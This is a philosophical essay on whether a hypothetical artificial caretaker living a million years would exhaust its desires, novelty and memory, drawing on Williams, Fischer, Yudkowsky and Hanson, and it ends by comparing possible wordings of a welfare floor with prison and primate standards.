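A hedonist rejects premise 1 because she thinks future pleasure is reason enough to go on. Even critics of human immortality sometimes accept this for animals. Burley (2008), in *Immortality and boredom*, cites Geoffrey Scarre's remark that an immortal sheep or rabbit might never get bored. Burley also cites Christine Overall's remark that a dog with breakfast and a walk to look forward to could probably be happy to wake up every day for eternity.

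Designers could build the caretaker to be like the dog. It would enjoy clean water while it was alive, but never want to stay alive for the sake of the water. Premise 1 implies that such a caretaker has no reason to live, but not that it is bored. Gorman's imagined Eternally Sleeping Beauty, who remembers nothing of being awake and has never formed a categorical desire, isn't bored either. Elina's boredom is an emotional reaction to having run out of categorical desires, so a mind could lack them without being bored. A welfare floor at hedonic zero would prevent that boredom, but a mind could still lack categorical desires.

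In *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, Mitchell-Yellin (2021) puts less weight on how Elina feels. Williams says at the start that an endless life would be meaningless, and Mitchell-Yellin interprets Elina's boredom as no longer seeing any reason to continue. On this reading, a drug that cheered her up would not solve her problem.

Mitchell-Yellin also doubts that desires can provide reasons to live. If Elina has lost all her categorical desires, and being the same person means keeping some of them, then she no longer exists and can't be bored. If she still has them but they no longer interest her, then having a categorical desire isn't enough to give someone a reason to live.

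He proposes that our reasons come from what we value. To value something is to think it good, to care how it fares, to see reason to care, and to want to protect it. Someone who wants a watch stops wanting it when she gets it, which is usually when she starts to value it. Success and repetition therefore threaten values much less than they threaten desires. One of his examples is a woman who married at eighteen and now, in her eighties, holds her dying husband's hand.

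Cheshire Calhoun objects that a thing can keep its value while we run out of ways to engage with it. Mitchell-Yellin answers that a parent who is too busy to mind a scratch on his watch still values it, as he would discover if it were about to be thrown away. This explains a brief lapse in concern well, but it is less convincing for a caretaker that hasn't minded anything for ten thousand years.

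In Mitchell-Yellin's view, an immortal person should worry more that the things she values will disappear. Nobody can protect a friend who has died or a landscape that no longer exists. Perfect safety can also cause trouble, because if an oracle assured the owner that her watch would be safe forever, she would no longer need to stay alive to look after it. The caretaker's guardians would therefore have to preserve what it values without making the caretaker unnecessary.

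### Desires that might never run out

Premise 3 holds that every categorical desire comes to an end. Fischer replies that some pleasures, such as those of food, music, sex and prayer, are repeatable forever if one spaces them out. He claims only that they could give someone a reason to prefer living on, not that they add up to a full human life. Corliss Lamont made a similar point when he said that he had been drinking water for sixty-two years and still loved it. His example is weaker than Fischer's, because the desire for water is conditional and few people stay alive in order to drink it.

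Shelly Kagan imagines an immortal mathematician who comes across a new problem and thinks "so what?", and an art lover who has got everything there is to get out of billions of works. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin suspect that Kagan treats art as a source of information, which a person can learn only once. They point out that it would be bizarre to say, "I've had many friends, and I've already got everything there is to get out of friendship."

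Gorman thinks boredom is a response to a lack of interest, so pleasure is the wrong thing to count. A favourite film is as good on the hundredth viewing as on the first, but by then the viewer has no new ways to notice, remember or judge what is in it. Human evidence suggests that the benefits of company can last for decades, which supports Fischer, but it doesn't settle Gorman's question of whether a pleasure that no longer interested anyone could still be something to live for.

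Yet Gorman also rejects premise 3, because some desires keep giving a person new things to do. A painter who wants to outdo all her earlier pictures can succeed and immediately want to outdo the new one. Someone who wants to do one good deed a day will do different things each day, since other people's needs keep changing.

Both examples have limits. The painter could keep improving forever, but by ever smaller amounts. If each advance were half the size of the one before, her 21st would be about a millionth as large as her first. Gorman sees no reason to expect such a slowdown, though there is no obvious reason to rule it out. The good deeds depend on somebody needing help, which the caretaker's guardians are trying to prevent. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin are more confident that problems won't run out, since new diseases keep emerging as doctors cure old ones.

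Jeremy Wisnewski accepts that categorical desires can run out but argues that they can come back. He imagines an immortal man who wants to become the best musician ever by mastering every instrument. After almost a million years he succeeds and sinks into boredom. A few hundred years later, somebody invents a new instrument, and he has something to live for again.

Burley replies that this musician has no right to be proud of himself. If Gulliver beats a team of highly trained Lilliputians in a race by walking briskly, he has little to be satisfied about, and a man with unlimited time to practise has a similar advantage over mortal musicians. This is a fair objection to wanting to be the best, but not to wanting to play well. Gorman objects more generally that the musician will care about a new instrument only if it differs from the old ones in an interesting way, and a trumpet with a slightly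 longer bell probably doesn't.

Even if Wisnewski is right, the musician spends centuries bored between instruments. Someone who could choose to die might well do so during the wait, unless the hope of a new instrument kept her going. If a caretaker were guaranteed a minimum level of welfare, centuries of boredom could violate that guarantee, however good the next instrument was.

Forgetting might shorten the wait before an activity becomes enjoyable again. Gorman sees no reason why someone shouldn't enjoy learning the piano again after a thousand-year break. But an astute immortal would realise, even if she had forgotten ever playing, that she had probably learned it before and grown tired of it. Some people would find relearning it so futile that they lost interest, though others might not care.

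### How many things one person can care about

Premise 2 is about the limits of a person's interests. Williams thinks each of us can care deeply about only some of the things there are to do, even if there are endlessly many. Gorman notes that excluding the projects a person would hate isn't enough, because removing finitely many projects from an infinite number still leaves infinitely many. Gorman finds the stronger limit Williams needs in the way interests grow out of earlier ones. A woman is free to start learning Japanese tomorrow, but after a thousand years of other pursuits she may be unable to care about it.

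She also can't simply decide to be interested. If she takes up Japanese only to avoid boredom, she cares about it the way a passenger who wants to get to London cares about finding her seat on the plane. Gorman thinks a life made up of such interests would alienate her from what she was doing.

This explains how someone could run out of things to care about, but not why everyone must. Rosati says we all know people who find just about everything interesting, and others who are content with very little. Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa support this objection with psychological research in *Immortality Without Boredom* (2009). They distinguish situational boredom, a response to particular circumstances, from habitual boredom, which resembles boredom proneness. Williams's argument requires pervasive and permanent boredom, and they argue that nothing known about its causes makes it inevitable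 in an endless life. But the research covers only ordinary lifetimes, so it can't show that people who are seldom bored would stay that way for tens of thousands of years.

Gorman concludes that the outcome depends on the person. An endless life will be bearable for someone who has, or can genuinely acquire, at least one desire that stays interesting for ever, or who doesn't mind repeating what she has forgotten. But she can't tell from an ordinary lifetime whether she meets either condition. Derek Parfit reportedly never tired of hearing *The Marriage of Figaro*, but he had only decades to test this. In *Immortality and Meaning* (2009), Burley similarly proposes that neither side of the dispute has firm grounds for its claims.

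### Becoming someone else

Elina might avoid boredom by changing. Aaron Smuts takes Williams to require that her future desires be exactly the ones she has now, and objects that people already live with a changing set of overlapping desires. Gorman thinks this reading makes the argument too easy to refute. Williams allows that a person might come to care about a future that now seems alien to her if she could see the series of changes leading to it.

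It is hard to say how much has to stay the same. Mitchell-Yellin cites studies by Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols in which people imagined meeting someone they had last seen forty years earlier, at the age of 25. They were most likely to judge him a different person if his moral traits had changed, for example if he could no longer tell right from wrong. Changes in his memory, personality or preferences mattered less. By this standard, Elina could replace all her hobbies and still be herself.

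Nichols has since explained that these judgments are about whether someone is the same sort of person, not whether he is literally the same individual. The judgments therefore show less about identity, but they may be the right kind of evidence for premise 6, because Williams wants to know which futures a person can care about.

Even if premise 6 is true, its consequences are milder than they seem. Suppose Elina's aims in each century overlap with those in the next, but after ten centuries none of her original aims remain. She never has a reason, in Williams's sense, to want the life she will be living a thousand years later. But she always has a reason to want the next hundred years, so there is never a time when she should refuse the elixir. Boredom could still make her life unbearable to live, but a gradual change in her aims need not do so.

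### How long, and with what way out

An endless life would outlast any finite list of desires, but a very long one might not. If Elina has five major projects at a time and each lasts 20 years, she needs 75 projects to fill 300 years. At the same rate, the caretaker would need 250,000 to fill a million. We can't tell from Williams's premises whether either number is too high, because they set no limit on how long a desire can last. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin find it implausible that 300 years would exhaust anyone's interest in life. Greene's *Value in Very Long Lives* (2017) describes a prominent line of argument that boredom would be unavoidable if our lives were merely much longer. That claim needs evidence about how fast interests wear out.

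Todd May and Martha Nussbaum have a different worry. We pursue things with energy because our time is limited, so a person with endless time might care about writing a novel but never begin. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin call this motivation-boredom, to distinguish it from Elina's content-boredom, in which she no longer cares about anything.

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that whether immortals could always put things off depends on the kind of immortality. People with medical immortality don't age or fall ill, but they can still die by falling off a cliff. The biologist Steven Austad calculated that they would live for 5,775 years on average, so they couldn't safely put everything off. Only true immortality, which means being unable to die from any cause, would guarantee that there was always more time. Even then, some opportunities would pass, because the pyramids would crumble and a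 child would take her first steps only once. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin also consider someone who knows that she could die but never will. She might feel so lucky that she was determined to make something of her life.

The caretaker is mortal in this sense too. At Austad's level of risk, its chance of lasting a million years would be about 1 in 10⁷⁵. To have an even chance, it would need a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1.4 million, which might be possible with enough spare copies. The caretaker's work would still have deadlines, since a leaking pipe has to be fixed promptly.

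Whether a person can end their life matters at least as much as how long it lasts. New Statesman's *Is the quest for immortality worse than death* (2019) asks readers whether they would drink an elixir of immortality if its effects were irreversible and suicide were impossible. Elina's situation was far less frightening because she could die simply by refusing the next dose.

Gorman treats choosing an endless life as a gamble. If each year of interest has positive value and each year of permanent boredom has negative value, an endless life is worth plus infinity to people who stay interested and minus infinity to people who become permanently bored. Someone who doesn't know which group she is in can't average the two, because infinity minus infinity has no definite value. Gorman therefore advises great caution.

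The expected value of a finite life can be calculated. Let an interested year be worth 1, a permanently bored year −1, and an ordinary life 100. Suppose a person is offered a million-year life that she can't end early, and she will be either interested or bored for almost all of it. She should accept only if her chance of staying interested is at least slightly above 50 percent. The gamble looks much better if she can end it early. Someone who is interested for 300 years and then bored for 50 before ending her life gets 250, still more than the 100 from an ordinary life. But those 50 years could fall below a welfare floor, regardless of how good the first 300 were.

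### When designers choose the character

Tsuruta reports in *The Makropulos Case Reconsidered* that most philosophers in this debate have argued that an immortal life would not be a human life. This is no objection to the caretaker, which need not be human. Williams's claim that character limits a person's desires to a finite number is also a claim about human psychology. Designers could give the caretaker an unusually wide range of interests, or a few that it never tired of. They could also decide how quickly new interests replaced old ones and whether it would find repetition futile.

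Engineers have less control over the other premises. Whether a mind needs categorical desires to have a reason to live is a philosophical question that they can't settle through design. They can give a mind desires that have no natural end, such as wanting to help others, but whether anyone needs help depends on circumstances outside the mind.

The identity condition becomes more important because designers could prevent boredom just by making the caretaker change faster. Suppose it has 1,000 interests and replaces 1 percent of them, chosen at random, every century. Half the original interests are gone after about 6,900 years. After 100,000 years, probably none are left, with nine-tenths of the caretaker's life still to come. If the designers want half the original interests to survive the million years, they can replace only about one every 1,400 years. If interests wear out faster than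 that, the caretaker will gradually run short of them.

The designers could avoid this problem by keeping a few traits constant and letting the rest change. Strohminger and Nichols's findings suggest that the constant traits should be moral ones, such as honesty and concern for friends. One also can't finish being honest or caring about friends, and Mitchell-Yellin would expect these traits to survive any amount of success. The caretaker might then not understand its later self's passion for beetles but still be glad that this later self would be kind to the same friends.

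Guardians who install a new passion whenever an old one fades avoid part of Gorman's objection, because the caretaker would care about the new subject itself and not merely use it to escape boredom. They still have to ask whether the passion could have grown out of what the caretaker already was. That question doesn't arise before the caretaker exists, because it has no aims yet that its future must fit. The designers therefore have the most freedom at the beginning, when they know least about how long its interests will last. They could learn more by running a fast mind first, but that mind would suffer if they had chosen badly.

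## Whether new and interesting experiences would run out

A caretaker that never lost its capacity to care might still run out of new things to care about, because many possible experiences are dull or nearly the same as others. For example, a picture made of 100 by 100 dots, each in one of 256 shades of grey, can take about 10^24,082 forms. A caretaker that looked at a new one every second for a million years would see only about 3 × 10^13 of them. But nearly all these pictures look like static, and a picture of a pond has 2.55 million near-copies that differ from it in the shade of a single dot, so someone who has seen one of them gains nothing from seeing the rest.

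Whether new and interesting experiences would run out depends on how many differ in kind from what a particular mind already knows. A Rubik's Cube has about 43 quintillion positions, and a mind that saw one every second would need more than a trillion years to see them all. Yet once it had learned one general method, it could solve the cube from any position, so nearly all of the positions would give it practice without teaching it anything new.

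### Learning uses up novelty

In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky uses the Rubik's Cube to ask how large "Fun Space" is, meaning the range of problems that a mind can enjoy working on. A person who has never seen anything like the cube learns several deep ideas from it, such as that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the others where they were. A second scrambled cube may still be difficult, but she already knows those ideas, and she would probably learn nothing so fundamental even from a four-dimensional version. Yudkowsky says that learning is fun but also uses up fun, because nobody can have the same insight twice. Deep insights use up the most because each one makes many other problems easy.

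Learning one language could leave much less to learn in the next. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) estimates that an average English-speaking adult has learned about 12.5 million bits of information about the language, of which about 12 million concern what words mean. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the meanings carried over perfectly to a second language, it would contain only about half a million new bits, or 4 percent as many as the first. Learning all of today's roughly 7,000 languages would then require about 3.4 billion bits instead of 87 billion. Meanings never match perfectly, so the true figure is between the two.

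Yudkowsky rejects the idea that an immortal should avoid boredom by making itself less intelligent, until even making table legs is difficult. A cleverer mind gets bored with some problems sooner, but it can attempt others that were previously beyond it. A chimpanzee can spend its life on tasks that would soon bore a person, but it can't understand a Rubik's Cube at all. At any level of ability, the enjoyable problems lie between the trivial and the impossible, and learning changes which problems are which. Someone who has solved the cube, for example, will find it easier to invent group theory, the branch of mathematics that describes the cube's moves.

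A mind that keeps growing might always find more to do. Suppose a mind of size *N* has *N*² problems worth solving, far fewer than the 2^*N* problems it could represent. If it stays at size 1,000 and solves one problem a day, it finishes all million of them in about 2,700 years. If it instead grows to size 1,001 in the first year, it gains 2,001 problems and solves only 365. Yudkowsky calls *N*² a ridiculously slow rate of growth and thinks even that would provide more fun than anyone could handle. He does find it sad that the mind would have to leave each level with most of its problems unsolved.

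The argument depends on how much more fun a mind can have each time it grows. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky points to the step from ape to human, which seems to have opened up far more problems than it made boring. He admits that he has no mathematical proof, and one step is little evidence about the next thousand. If every further thousand years of interest required a mind twice as large, a million years would take 1,000 doublings. The mind would end up about 10^301 times its original size, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

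Yudkowsky also looks for an endless supply of novelty in mathematics. The Busy Beaver problem is to find how long the simplest kind of computer, with a given number of internal states and a blank memory, can run before it stops. With one to four states, the longest runs take 1, 6, 21 and 107 steps. With five, the longest takes 47,176,870 steps, as mathematicians proved in 2024. No single program can work out the answer for every number of states, so the longest-running machine of each size may behave in a way that no summary of the earlier ones covers. Yudkowsky finds this suggestive but not conclusive.

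Even if he is right, this helps only a mind with unlimited time. The record for six states is more than 10^2,879 steps. A caretaker that watched a billion steps a second would see about 3 × 10^22 in a million years. One reader of the essay also doubted that such discoveries would be worth having and found an eternity of proving useless theorems more horrifying than an eternity of bliss.

### New to whom

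Another reader pointed out that minds may one day copy insights directly from each other. Slowly learning what one could copy would then feel like a pretence, so people could enjoy discovering an insight only if it were new to everyone. The reader doubted that the universe contains enough natural problems for this. People could invent more, but the reader saw no reason to prefer solving the latest invented puzzle to making the latest table leg.

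Large populations make new discoveries scarcer for minds that want to be first. If a trillion minds share a billion possible discoveries, at most one mind in a thousand can be the sole discoverer of anything. A mind that only wants to learn doesn't have this problem, because it can still learn from Shakespeare's plays no matter how many others have read them. According to Bayesian Investor, Bostrom spends many pages of *Deep Utopia* on whether long lives and astronomical populations would exhaust the opportunities to be interesting. The answer must depend partly on whether a mind wants to be first or only to learn.

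In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, Hanson criticises Bostrom's book for asking what people like Bostrom would want from such a future, rather than what far more capable creatures would do there. He expects values to change a great deal, and notes that Bostrom says little about honour or the wish for countless descendants. What interests humans is therefore a poor guide for a designer judging how much the caretaker has left to enjoy. The caretaker might find endless interest in the chemistry of one pond but little in all of human literature.

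Other minds may supply more novelty than things do, because they adapt to what we learn about them. A chess player who masters an opponent's favourite opening will soon face a different one. One reader of *Complex Novelty* predicted that once minds ran out of challenges in nature, they would turn to violent conflict with each other. Another replied that rivals can keep each other busy with no more violence than a game of chess.

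Things can also surprise us, though less often. A reader who defended Peer imagined him finding small creatures in the wood of his 89,402nd table leg and having to rethink everything he knew about table legs. The reader put the chance of a useful discovery at perhaps 1 in 162,329 for each leg. If the caretaker had the same chance of learning something from each daily water check, it would make about 2,250 discoveries in a million years, an average of one every 444 years.

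### What the billionth insight adds

The value of a long supply of insights depends on how quickly each new insight becomes less valuable than the last. Astral Codex Ten quotes a passage in which Bostrom tells his students that they progress more slowly, in percentage terms, than when they were younger, but now work at a higher level of sophistication. If percentage progress is what matters, each insight is worth less as the mind learns more, since the second insight doubles the total but the millionth increases it by only about a millionth.

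Suppose the *n*th insight is worth 1/*n*. The first million insights are then worth about 14.4 in total, and the first billion about 21.3, so a life with a thousand times as many insights is worth only about one and a half times as much. Other assumptions give very different results.

| Value of the *n*th insight | Total for a million | Total for a billion | How many times more the longer list is worth |
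|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no decline) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 1/√*n* | 1,999 | 63,244 | 32 |
| 1/*n* | 14.4 | 21.3 | 1.5 |
| 1/*n*² | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.0 |

If the *n*th insight is worth 1/*n*², the first ten provide 94 percent of the total value, so a mind could gain most of it in less than an ordinary lifespan. Nobody has measured which row is right. Yudkowsky's argument suggests that the value of each new insight could even rise, because some insights are out of reach until a mind has had others. For example, a mathematician usually has her best idea decades after she learns to count. The declining rows better fit a mind of fixed ability, since it will tend to find the easy and important ideas early.

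### Tea

Bostrom points out that a cup of tea, unlike an insight, can be just as good the next time. He grants that an epiphany may bring more intense value for a moment, but "you can always put another kettle on." Over a long life, being able to repeat an experience matters more than how intense it is.

Suppose the caretaker has one insight a day, worth 1/*n* on day *n*, and one cup of tea, always worth 0.001. On the first day the insight is worth a thousand times as much as the tea. By the 1,000th day they are equal, and after about 27 years the tea has contributed as much in total as the insights. Over a million years, the insights add up to about 20 and the tea to 365,000. Even if the tea slowly lost its appeal, with each century's tea worth 1 percent less than the previous century's, its total would still approach 3,650.

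Someone who values interestingness for its own sake will reject this sum, because she doesn't think any number of cups can replace understanding *King Lear*. But if the value of each new insight falls as 1/*n*, she has to accept that almost all of the caretaker's life adds very little of what she most cares about. By its thousandth year, that life would already have nearly two-thirds of the insight value it will ever have.

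Machines could produce new art faster than anyone could enjoy it, but Bostrom is unsure whether a life of a billion years would exhaust all possible art. If it did, he suggests, people could keep adjusting their standards of interest slightly to notice ever finer differences. This can be real learning, as when a wine taster learns to recognise wine from a particular hillside, but it can also amount to treating a change in one grey dot as a new picture. A reasonable test is whether noticing the finer difference helps the mind understand anything else.

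Yudkowsky finds a similar limit in food. Tastes, smells and textures combine into an enormous but finite number of possible meals. A new sense no more complex than taste would not help for long, because the mind would get bored with it at the same rate. He also finds it unsatisfying that eating no longer requires any achievement, as hunting once did. The caretaker can enjoy the tea without finding it new or having earned it, so neither complaint applies to it.

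### How long a memory takes to fill

Whether something is new to a mind depends on what the mind remembers, and memory has limits. *How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986) estimates by several methods that an adult holds around 10⁹ bits of learned information. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes the experiments behind this figure. People read texts, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and took a test minutes or days later. Researchers often compared their scores with those of people who had never encountered the material, to correct for lucky guesses. With every kind of material, people retained about 2 bits per second spent on it.

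Merkle thinks the lifetime total is accurate only to within about a factor of ten, and Mollica and Piantadosi mention a detailed published critique, to which Landauer replied. More recent figures for memory champions are of a similar size to the estimate of 2 bits a second. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, report that the record holder for binary digits memorised 1,467 in five minutes, or about 5 bits a second. The fastest person to memorise a pack of cards took in about 18 bits a second. These champions had trained for the task and had to remember the material for only a few minutes, so 2 bits a second is believable for ordinary people over longer periods.

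Merkle gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ bits for the brain's raw capacity, based on the number of synapses, the connections between nerve cells. A mind learning 2 bits a second around the clock would take about 16 million years to fill 10¹⁵ bits, so a million years of learning would use about 6 percent of that capacity. It would fill 10¹³ bits in about 160,000 years, with most of the caretaker's life still to come.

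Usable capacity may be much smaller than total capacity. Landauer speculates that people can retrieve facts so flexibly and creatively because their brains have far more capacity than they need for storage. On the figures above, the brain's capacity is at least 10,000 times larger than its contents. If the caretaker needed the same ratio, a memory of 10¹⁵ bits could hold only 10¹¹ bits of usable knowledge, and it would be full after about 1,600 years.

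The caretaker might finish the habitat's library before its memory is full. Zheng and Meister estimate that English text carries about 1 bit of information per character, since readers can guess most letters from the ones before. A book of 100,000 words then contains about 500,000 bits, and a library of ten million such books contains about 5 trillion. The caretaker could memorize the whole library in about 80,000 years and fill only half of a memory of 10¹³ bits. For the remaining 920,000 years, it would depend on new books, new people or its own ideas.

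### Growing, forgetting or ceasing to learn

Once its memory is full, a mind has to grow, forget or stop learning. The storage needed to grow looks cheap, at least for a digital mind. Learning two bits a second would fill about 8 megabytes a year, or 8 terabytes in a million years, which fits on a single hard drive. Landauer's margin of 10,000 would raise that to 80,000 terabytes, which a rich society could still afford if it wanted only a few such minds.

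Connecting the memories is probably harder than storing them. Yudkowsky doubts that one human brain could hold every distinct lesson in human history without breaking down under so many unrelated associations. He thinks a mind would have to become more intelligent at least fast enough to fit new knowledge together with old, using larger concepts that cover more of its experience. But a mind with new concepts will also see its old life differently. Bayesian Investor expects that their own feelings about needing a purpose would change a great deal over millions of years. After enough growth, the caretaker might look back on its first century as an adult looks back on infancy. Someone who values development would welcome that change, but it would worry anyone who shares Williams's concern that a person should have reason to want her own future.

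A mind that forgets can enjoy old things again without extra hardware, but this works for a library only if the library contains more than the mind can remember. A caretaker with 10¹³ bits of memory that overwrote its oldest memories first would still know the whole library by heart when it reached the last book. The guardians would have to at least double the library or make the caretaker forget faster. People also tend to relearn things faster than they first learned them, even if they don't remember having known them, so the second discovery may be shorter and less exciting.

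The caretaker would also lose its past. With a memory that reaches back 160,000 years, it would remember nothing in its 900,000th year of the friends it had in its first, unless someone had kept a record. It could avoid some of this loss by permanently storing 1 percent of everything it learned. Over a million years, this would take up about 6 percent of its 10¹³-bit memory, and new memories could keep replacing old ones in the rest. This is gentler than the deliberate erasures that designers might impose, though the caretaker would still have to choose which few memories of each friend to keep.

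If it stopped learning, the caretaker would keep its whole past and could still enjoy tea and other renewable pleasures. But even a quiet life requires some learning. The caretaker could not remember a new visitor's name or the pump it had repaired that morning, like a patient with severe amnesia who greets the same doctor as a stranger every day. Every conversation would be new to it, but it could not make new friends.

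### Growing inflexible with age

A mind with plenty to learn and room to store it might still become worse at learning. Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of "ems", software copies of human brains, most of which work near their peak productivity at a subjective age of 50 or more. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he says an em has a useful career of perhaps one subjective century and must then retire to a slower speed, because minds become less flexible as they gain experience, even without an ageing body.

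Human evidence on whether experience makes minds less flexible is hard to interpret. Older people do worse on average at unfamiliar puzzles, though they often know more than the young. But their brains have also aged physically, as an emulated brain would not, so it is unclear how much of the decline comes from experience alone. Hanson compares minds to large computer programs, which become harder to change as programmers adapt them to one need after another. The analogy is reasonable, but we can't use it to estimate how fast a mind would lose flexibility.

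Hanson's figure of a century also reflects competition. He expects wages to fall so low that they barely cover the cost of running an em (a brain emulation), so a small loss of flexibility could make a younger copy the better hire. An em that lost its job for this reason might still be able to learn new things, such as playing the cello. His scenario covers far less than a million years. He expects ems to run at about 1,000 times human speed and thinks their era may last only a year or two, which is 1,000 to 2,000 subjective years.

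Over a million years, though, even a gradual decline in the rate of learning would matter more than any limit on memory. Suppose the caretaker starts by learning 2 bits a second and this rate halves every century. It would never learn more than about 9 billion bits, only a few times what a person learns in a lifetime. More than 99.999 percent of a memory of 10¹⁵ bits would stay empty, and most of the library would go unread.

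More memory or a larger library would not fix the caretaker's declining ability to learn. The guardians could restart it from an early copy, which would be more flexible but would lack everything the caretaker had learned since the copy was made. Engineers might instead replace a small part of the mind at a time, so that some of it was always new. The caretaker would then keep its ability to learn, but each replacement would erase some of the knowledge held in the old parts.

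## How a welfare floor could be worded for a very long life

The caretaker's guardians have promised it a minimum level of welfare, so someone has to define what would break that promise. Governments already set minimum standards for prisoners and laboratory monkeys, whose surroundings other people control almost completely. These standards cover years rather than millennia, but they show how well-meant wording can fail.

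### Prisoners and monkeys

The best-known prison standard is the UN General Assembly's *United Nations Standard Minimum Rules for the Treatment of Prisoners* (2016), also called the Nelson Mandela Rules. It defines solitary confinement as confinement "for 22 hours or more a day without meaningful human contact", and calls it prolonged when it lasts more than 15 consecutive days. The rules, which don't bind states, forbid prolonged and indefinite solitary confinement and permit shorter periods only in exceptional cases, as a last resort and with independent review.

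These thresholds limit prisoners' isolation but don't protect them from monotony. Someone who talks to a visitor for three hours a day and stares at a wall for the rest isn't in solitary confinement. Other rules come closer to addressing boredom. Prisoners who don't work outdoors should get at least an hour of exercise in the open air each day, weather permitting, and sentenced prisoners should have enough useful work to fill a normal working day. Prisons should also provide recreation and cultural activities. But the rules don't limit how dull the work may be.

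The word "consecutive" also leaves a loophole. Guards who interrupted the isolation every sixteenth day could isolate a prisoner for about 342 days a year without any stretch counting as prolonged, though they would still have to convince the reviewers that each stretch was as short as possible. For a fast mind, the rule would also have to specify whose days it counts. A caretaker running at 10,000 times human speed experiences 15 days in about 130 seconds, so leaving it alone for ten minutes would isolate it for more than two months of its own time.

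The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Environment enhancement to promote psychological well-being* (2014) requires laboratories, dealers and exhibitors to have a plan "adequate to promote the psychological well-being of nonhuman primates". The plan must address the animals' need for company and enrich their cages with things like perches, swings, objects to handle and food that takes work to get. If a laboratory restrains an animal for more than 12 hours, it must let the animal move freely for at least one continuous hour a day.

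That hour is not guaranteed, because an approved experiment can require continuous restraint. A research committee can also exempt an animal from the whole enrichment plan for scientific reasons, and need only review the exemption once a year. The animals therefore lose the protection when it conflicts with the purpose they are kept for. A society that needed its caretakers' work might be tempted to write a similar exemption into their welfare floor.

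The regulation doesn't specify how often a cage needs something new. The National Academies see this flexibility as acknowledging that no single plan could suit every primate, but the flexibility made the rule hard to enforce. USDA's *Animal Welfare; Draft Policy on Environment Enhancement for Nonhuman Primates* (1999) reports that facilities didn't necessarily know how to write an adequate plan and that the department's own inspectors had asked how to judge one. The draft would have had facilities change the animals' objects often enough to keep them novel, record how often they did so, and give each animal control over something, such as a door or the lighting.

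In 2014 four animal protection groups complained that laboratories could still meet the requirements without meeting their intent, according to the Federal Register's *Petition To Develop Specific Ethologically Appropriate Standards for Nonhuman Primates* (2015). Checking only for visible distress doesn't solve this problem. USDA's *Final Report on Environmental Enhancement to Promote the Psychological Well-Being* (1999) criticises facilities that considered their programmes adequate because no animal looked distressed, even though the law was supposed to make them act before distress appeared.

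A cage can also become less interesting even when nobody removes anything. In *Evaluating enrichment use in group-housed rhesus macaques (Macaca mulatta)*, Ciminelli, Witham and Bateson (2024) used cameras and image-recognition software to follow twelve groups of monkeys at a British breeding colony after they got a new puzzle. Interaction with it fell by about 2 percent a day, or a little over two-fifths in four weeks. Nine groups had a drum that staff filled with raisins every Monday, and they still used it months after it arrived. They moved it even more on Thursdays, when it was empty. Heavy use doesn't prove enjoyment, because the monkeys may have been frustrated, or more of them may have got a turn once nobody was guarding the raisins.

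### Four wordings and four minds

None of these standards was meant for a mind that lives for a million years. The wordings in the rest of this section are original analysis, as are the hypothetical minds used to test them, the verdicts, the calculations and the proposed compromises. Feelings are scored from −10 to 10, with hedonic zero at 0.

- **Every moment:** the mind never feels worse than zero.
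- **Average:** its average feeling is above zero over any period of 100 years.
- **Cap:** it never feels worse than −3, and never spends more than 30 days in a row below zero.
- **Conditions:** it always has variety, company, power over its own settings and a way to stop.

The first mind is a caretaker with ordinary boredom that usually feels 2 but is bored for an hour each day and feels −1. The second is a caretaker that cannot be bored and always feels 2. The third is an explorer that badly wants a map of a barren cave system. It spends ten years at −1 making the map and the next ninety at 3, studying what it found. The fourth feels 2 for 100,000 years in unchanging conditions, then its baseline falls to −0.5 and stays there.

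| | Every moment | Average | Cap | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caretaker with ordinary boredom | Broken daily | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Caretaker that cannot be bored | Kept | Kept | Kept | Broken if guardians leave it alone with nothing new, even if it doesn't mind |
| Explorer | Broken for ten years | Kept | Broken after 30 days | Kept, if it can turn back |
| Mind whose baseline slips | Broken immediately | Broken after 80 years | Broken after 30 days | Kept, unless the slip has taken away its power over its settings |

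The every-moment wording gives strict suffering-focused people like Pearce almost everything they want. It rules out the explorer's life, which growth-oriented people want to allow, unless the explorer's hopes for the map keep every hour pleasant overall. It is also very hard to keep, because a million years contain about 3.2 × 10¹³ seconds. If each second had a one-in-a-trillion chance of being bad, the caretaker could expect about 32 bad seconds. A society that chose this wording would need to say what it owed the caretaker after each failure.

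The average suits growth-oriented people because good years can offset hard ones, but good years can also offset torture. A mind that spent 16 years out of every 100 at −10 and the rest at 2 would still average 0.08. Anyone who thinks that no happiness makes up for torture has to reject this wording. Averaging over a shorter period helps. With a yearly average, no mind could spend a whole year at −10, but the explorer would have to stay at home. Averaging over one second is practically the same as the every-moment wording.

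The cap excludes agony, the main concern of most people with suffering-focused views, but allows frustration and practice. In *Serious Stories* (2009), Yudkowsky considers a similar choice between removing all pain and removing only some of it. According to a LessWrong summary, he prefers a world without the more grinding and pointless kinds of pain, though he doesn't know whether that could last.

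One difficulty is that a mind may judge its pains against the worst it has known. A LessWrong discussion of the essay considers whether a speck of dust in the eye would feel like torture to someone who had never felt anything worse. If so, lowering the cap on pain would only make milder pains feel like torture. The guardians should therefore tie the cap to a measure other than the mind's own ratings, although nobody has such a measure yet.

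The other difficulty is where to draw the line. *Against negative utilitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts with one headache containing 100,000 units of pain. Five headaches of 99,999 units are presumably worse, and 25 of 99,998 are worse again. If this continues, some vast number of mild headaches is worse than the terrible one, so no pain seems too strong to be outweighed by enough milder pain. This is a problem for anyone who thinks −3.1 is infinitely worse than −3, but less of a problem for a legal limit. Prison staff need a fixed number of days they can follow, even though isolation doesn't suddenly become unbearable on the sixteenth day.

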